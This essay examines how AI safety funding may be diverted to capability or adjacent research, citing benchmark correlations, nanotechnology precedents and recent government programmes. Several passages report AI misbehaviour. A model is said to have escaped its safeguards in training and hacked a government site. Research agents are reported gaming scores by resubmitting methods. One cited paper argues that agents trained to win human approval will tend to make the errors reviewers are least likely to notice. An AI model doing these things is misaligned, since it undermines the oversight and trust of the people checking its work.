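A project can also fit a safety programme's wording but mostly make AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

Researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

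Scores on several safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a better general model. On other benchmarks, more capable models were not reliably better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, and they showed more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

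The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and always says it is 90 percent sure, while another answers 60 percent correctly and says it is 60 percent sure. Both know exactly how reliable they are. The Brier score, on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result:

better model = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

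weaker model = 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The first model appears much safer only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated closely with general capability, while a measure of only the match between confidence and accuracy did not.

These correlations describe models that were available by 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because people are better off with models that repeat fewer falsehoods, but its scores would probably have improved without safety funding. A year earlier, NSF had ruled out projects that gained safety mainly through better performance.

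For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. The review found that weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring still often undermined claims about what the benchmarks measured.

Grants do not come with a score, so nobody can calculate the same correlation for them, but the funders' descriptions include similar cases. One Alignment Project grant went to the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Silverstein and a colleague had published the method in 2022 as a general-purpose optimiser. The project will test whether it makes training more predictable and easier to steer towards safe results. According to the AI Security Institute, the project will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve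 performance. If only the speed and performance work succeeds, the grant will have improved capabilities.

ARIA expects its tools to help AI companies too. Dalrymple told ARIA that companies could use them to train models in formal reasoning, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than an ordinary software test. He thought both sides would benefit, because models that write better proofs would make the safety tools more useful. That may be right, but the same reasoning skills could apply to many other purposes. Whether the work makes AI safer overall depends on whether the ability to check what AI systems do improves faster than the abilities that make checking necessary.

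### What the award lists leave out

The programmes are too new to judge by their results. NSF's projects last up to three or four years, so some will still be running in 2028. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and the first Alignment Project grants date from 2026. Myers found that redirection faded after four to five years, and none of these programmes has run long enough to test for the same effect.

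Award abstracts are also poor evidence of what researchers will do in the laboratory. NSF required every proposal title to begin with "SLES", the programme's initials, so the label appears on every project whatever its content. Some applicants also copied wording from NSF's call. CPS-VO's abstract for *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats 28 consecutive words from the call, up to the point where "high-stakes" environments become "complex" ones. The researchers may have planned excellent safety research, but a keyword search for the programme's vocabulary would have matched text that NSF wrote.

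The AI Security Institute has better evidence. It asked applicants to its Alignment Project for up to five earlier papers, patents or other outputs relevant to their proposals, and it received more than 800 applications and rejected most of them. Anyone with access to the application forms could compare the winners' proposals with their earlier work, then check in a few years what the rejected applicants did without the money.

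## Which capture mechanisms would recur in AI safety funding

Governments still spend far less on AI safety than on nanotechnology or biodefense. The American centre that tests AI systems gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Larger sums may follow. Britain announced about £600 million of AI funding in October 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their vote. It is not yet known how Congress will respond.

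Suppose a government commits at least $500 million over five years to preventing serious harm from AI. The table estimates the chance that each mechanism would affect at least a fifth of that money within ten years. A fifth is close to the share of nanotechnology safety spending that failed GAO's test in 2006. The percentages are judgements based on the three older programmes and the first AI safety awards, and a reasonable person could put any of them 20 points higher or lower.

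| Mechanism | Condition that produced it before | Likelihood | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened definition | The programme needed many supporters, and established fields helped to define it | 90% | Auditors find that over four fifths of the money went to the risks named at the launch |
| Reclassification | Many agencies reported their own figures | 60% | A project list with start dates shows that almost every project is new |
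| Relabelling | Scientists proposed their own projects while other money was scarce | 75% | Most winners take up questions absent from their earlier papers, and rejected applicants do not |
| Peer selection by established fields | Reviewers came from fields that wanted the money | 65% | Alignment researchers and reviewers from older fields choose mostly the same projects |
| Substitution | Two budgets could pay for the same project | 45% | Old grants stay on their old accounts, and companies do not cut their own safety research |
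| Lasting infrastructure | The programme built laboratories that needed money every year | 35% | The government closes facilities when their first projects end |

### A definition that already includes chips and robots

The British package shows how quickly the definition of AI security can widen. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists items that total £621 million, of which £415 million is for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute. The other £206 million, a third of the total, includes £60 million to invest in companies that use AI in robotics and manufacturing, £18 million for a chip design academy and £30 million for regional mayors.

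The government announced these as AI measures in a national budget, so it did not necessarily mislead anyone about the robots. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also linked them to security. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes him on "building more of the critical technology our security depends on", a description that could cover almost any part of the computer industry.

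The largest share, £165 million, is for biosecurity, including £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. This is a sensible response to the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. But a microbiologist who described her plague research as biodefense in 2003 might now describe it as protection against AI.

### Who counts, who applies and who judges

Reclassification was easy under the nanotechnology initiative because each agency decided which of its projects to count. A single fund with a public list of winners, such as Britain's Alignment Project, leaves little room for it, but a large American programme could easily be split among agencies as the nanotechnology initiative was. Lau and colleagues say that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and divided responsibility in Congress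 tends to produce divided budgets. An administration that wants to impress voters quickly could then count existing robotics and cybersecurity projects as AI safety.

The pressure to relabel research is stronger now than it was for nanotechnology. Physicists and chemists adopted the word "nanotechnology" when funding for their fields was stagnant, but American scientists now face a decline. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* relays American press reports that the administration wanted to direct undistributed NSF money towards priorities such as AI and quantum computing. NSF said it had moved the money to invest in its own priorities, which matched the administration's.

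Most of this money is for AI in general, so a computer scientist can pursue it without claiming to work on safety. That may keep some relabelled projects out of safety programmes while those programmes are small. If the programmes grow, she will need to change only a few more words in her proposal to present her project as safety research.

Reviewers could stop her, but few know the field. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious work evaluating AI safety grants. A much bigger programme would have to borrow reviewers from machine learning, robotics and security, who would prefer proposals they know how to judge.

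Academic publishing has a similar effect. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* argued that AI conferences mostly accept papers that demonstrate something that works or use theory to explain a known phenomenon. Both are hard to do in research on a danger that no existing system poses. The commenter admitted to having little data, but a doctoral student who needs publications has an obvious reason to choose a different subject.

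### Old budgets and new buildings

NSF already funds research on robust and verifiable software, so if it ran a large AI safety programme, it could move existing grants to the new account, as NIAID did. A new institute would have fewer existing grants to move, which is the main reason the estimate for substitution is below 50 percent.

Public money could also replace private money. AI companies and philanthropists both pay for safety research. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and Transformer put the combined value of their pledges at $37.8 billion, although nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. If a government funds a project that one of these donors would have supported, it is paying for work that would have been funded anyway. The donor's money may then go to other safety research or to a different cause, such as malaria nets.

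Lasting infrastructure seems less likely because AI safety researchers mostly need salaries and computing time. Computers also become outdated within a few years, so an agency has to decide again whether to buy them, whereas a level 4 laboratory can last for decades. Britain is still setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments", according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). CNA reports £100 million of public money for the lab and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the wider biosecurity initiative. If those sums make up the £300 million, most of it is credit for the companies' own products. The lab may well continue after the concern that led to it has faded, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the British package.

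### The likeness to molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the closest historical parallel to preventing an AI catastrophe. In both cases, a small group outside the main disciplines proposed a goal that many experts doubted, while much larger fields worked on related subjects. Drexler's supporters had an institute and a newsletter, and the people most worried about AI had a few non-profit organisations, online forums and a handful of donors.

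Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, investigated molecular manufacturing before it helped to pay for NSF's safety programme. It recorded criticism of Drexler's ideas by Smalley, Jones and the Royal Society, and Drexler's reply that his critics had misunderstood him and that building things "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular version of his proposal. Arguments about catastrophic AI often follow the same pattern. An official without technical training has trouble telling whether a critic has refuted the idea or only a simplified version of it, and may find it safer to fund research that nobody disputes.

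The established fields can also deliver results sooner. In *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, Jones describes an "economy of promises", in which scientists justify today's funding with extravagant claims about the future. He says nanotechnology was promoted with a grand vision but achieved most in the areas closest to earlier research, and he saw the same tension in synthetic biology. In AI safety, the grand vision is preventing a catastrophe, and the work closest to earlier research includes making robots reliable and keeping data private.

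*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives a more favorable account of what happened to nanotechnology. It argues that the useful science did not depend on the public image of tiny machines, so vaccines and television screens could benefit even though nobody built an assembler. It suggests that the AI industry probably could not give up its own founding image as easily.

AI safety funding could produce useful results, such as a car that brakes properly in snow, that would not make up for losing control of a much more capable system. Displacing Drexler's goal of building assemblers did little identifiable harm, because the world got by without them. But if the people who fear an AI catastrophe are right, a programme that achieves everything except preventing one will have failed, and discoveries made afterwards will be no use. It would also be hard to notice in time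 that the goal had been displaced. Anyone can see that nobody has built an assembler, but a year without a catastrophe could mean either that the research worked or that the danger never existed.

### Where the likeness fails

Advanced AI systems, unlike assemblers, already exist, so researchers can test whether they lie under pressure or obey instructions hidden in a document. Some failures have already happened outside the laboratory. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website on health statistics. In October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The second case shows what capable models can do and provides little evidence about their goals, but legislators can compare the research with both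 cases. A routine robotics project is harder to pass off as safety research when a minister wants to know how to prevent another break-in.

Failures that anyone can measure may also attract serious researchers. *Quantum vs nano* (2023) doubts that the government's initiative and Smalley's criticism are enough to explain why molecular nanotechnology stalled. Like molecular nanotechnology, quantum computing emerged in the 1980s, built on Feynman's ideas, and received little money in its first decade. Then in 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break common forms of encryption, which gave physicists a definite reason to build one. Molecular nanotechnology never had a comparable result. AI safety has no single breakthrough like Shor's either, but it has plenty of definite tasks for newcomers.

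The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also do much of the safety research. They can change how a model is trained, which a university usually cannot do with a commercial model. If established fields absorbed a public programme, the companies' research would continue, so the loss would be smaller than it was for Drexler's followers. But companies have less reason to study dangers that do not affect their products, or to publish results that embarrass them. Public money and independent testing are most useful in those areas. According to the Associated Press, the American testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Those are bigger problems than a fall in the quality of its research grants would be.

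These differences apply mainly to present systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely give a very advanced system the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean for the system they care about. So the parallel with molecular manufacturing is stronger for the failures AI safety's founders feared most than for those people can already observe.

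### The argument over public money since 2022

In January 2022, *Action* (Murphy, 2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help persuade NSF to choose AI safety as a topic for its Convergence Accelerator programme. The idea came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who said that a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation and spend $9 million on it. She expected NSF funding for AI safety to draw more researchers to the field and influence later funding.

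A commenter on *Action* replied that private funders already had more money than good applicants. The commenter added that NSF's reviewers might have impressive qualifications but understand the problem poorly, and that the grants would go to "existing academics in related fields who are able to reframe their research". Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He knew several people who had accepted government grants and believed every one of them regretted it. He also named nanotechnology as a field that such funding had derailed. His acquaintances were not a random sample, and molecular manufacturing had almost no funding to lose, but he was right that a new funder can change what a field rewards.

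Another participant worried that universities would settle on the wrong way of thinking about AI safety and then resist a better one. He put the chance of something like this at 6 percent or more. Supporters answered that NSF's approval would make the subject respectable, and that many more intelligent people would work on it. One suggested, as a compromise, that NSF fund only mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its answers. Most alignment researchers considered this field useful, and it was specific enough to leave less room for the research to drift from its purpose.

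The 2023 commenter who had described the habits of AI conferences also predicted that most new money would go to making current systems do what their developers intend, to research on privacy and other aspects of responsible use, and to traditional hazard analysis for machines that contain AI. NSF's robotics projects and Britain's systemic safety grants fit that prediction well. The commenter did not expect anyone to fund research on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity. The Alignment Project, which focuses narrowly on dangerous behaviour, is at least a partial counterexample.

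Someone else in the same discussion thought that most academic work would miss the point or even speed up AI development, but that 0.05 percent of it, or one paper in 2,000, might be critical. That one paper could justify the whole programme if someone recognised its importance.

By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether to involve universities to how to do it quickly. *Industrializing a small field*, published that August, predicts a large wave of funding and criticises funders for waiting for applications. It argues that they should approach senior researchers in neighbouring fields and pay entire computer science groups to change focus, much as Vannevar Bush recruited American physicists during the Second World War. It notes that the Alignment Project has funded several cryptographers but has given only one of them a grant explicitly for verification, which the essay says more people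 should study.

This plan would make it easier for researchers to change subjects, because a whole group can share new equipment and train its students in the new subject. But the group can also keep its old habits, and a funder who has recruited its leader personally may be reluctant to cut it off. The plan is therefore safest for subjects where the funder can say exactly what it wants, as with Bush's physicists, who had a bomb to build and a way to test it.

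### Research agents and the cost of changing topic

AI systems may also make it easier for researchers to change topic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave research tasks to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model and tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They saw their scores but not the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

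For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not known about. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

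The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, plus the cost of the processors for training, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a better score. Above all, the agents need a benchmark to improve on, so the study does not show that they can help with failures nobody can yet measure.

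Even so, a cryptographer who wanted to study sycophancy could use such agents to survey the literature and run her first experiments. Her results might be rather conventional, since 98 percent of the agents' methods on sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from the dominant literature. Funders who recruit cryptographers for new ideas will be disappointed if the agents lead all the cryptographers back to that approach. Chen and colleagues made the agents more original by rejecting familiar proposals, but in later tests the new method did better on one failure and worse on another.

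The earlier example of a scientist who reads a call for a $2 million grant shows what cheaper research might do. Suppose agents cut all her switching and application costs by 80 percent and leave her chances of winning unchanged:

| Response | Chance of winning | Switching cost | Cost of applying | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | 10% | 0 | $4,000 | $196,000 |
| Adjust at the margin | 15% | $120,000 | $10,000 | $272,000 |
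| Change topic | 12% | $300,000 | $30,000 | $174,000 |

Adjusting is now better than relabelling, so agents would bring her somewhat closer to the mission. A complete change is still the worst of the three options. It would become the best only if her chance of winning rose above about 18 percent, and reviewers might not give a newcomer enough credit for experiments run by an agent to raise it that far.

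Agents can improve a relabelled proposal too. If they raised its chance of winning to 14 percent and did nothing for the others, relabelling would be worth $276,000 and would narrowly become the best choice again. There is some evidence that AI helps applicants fit their proposals to what an agency funds. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied grant proposals from two American universities and public records of NSF and NIH awards. They estimated from the wording how much each applicant had used a language model. When the same scientist used one more heavily, her proposal tended to be closer to what the agency had recently funded. At NIH, proposals with heavy use were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with light use. They found no such link at NSF.

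These are correlations, and scientists may use AI more for their safer projects. The similarity also seems to go deeper than vocabulary, because when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts came no closer to recently funded work. The findings are therefore weak evidence that applicants relabel unchanged projects. They fit better with applicants choosing or shaping projects to resemble previously funded ones, which would be a problem for a safety programme whose first grants went to established fields.

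Cheap research would also give funders more to judge. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to end up like a funding body, reviewing results that agents produce. They argue that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents built on the same model may also share a mistake. Ten studies that each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons will almost never all be wrong. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10 percent chance of being false, there is a 10 percent chance that they are all wrong, and funding more studies that rely on it won't reduce that chance.
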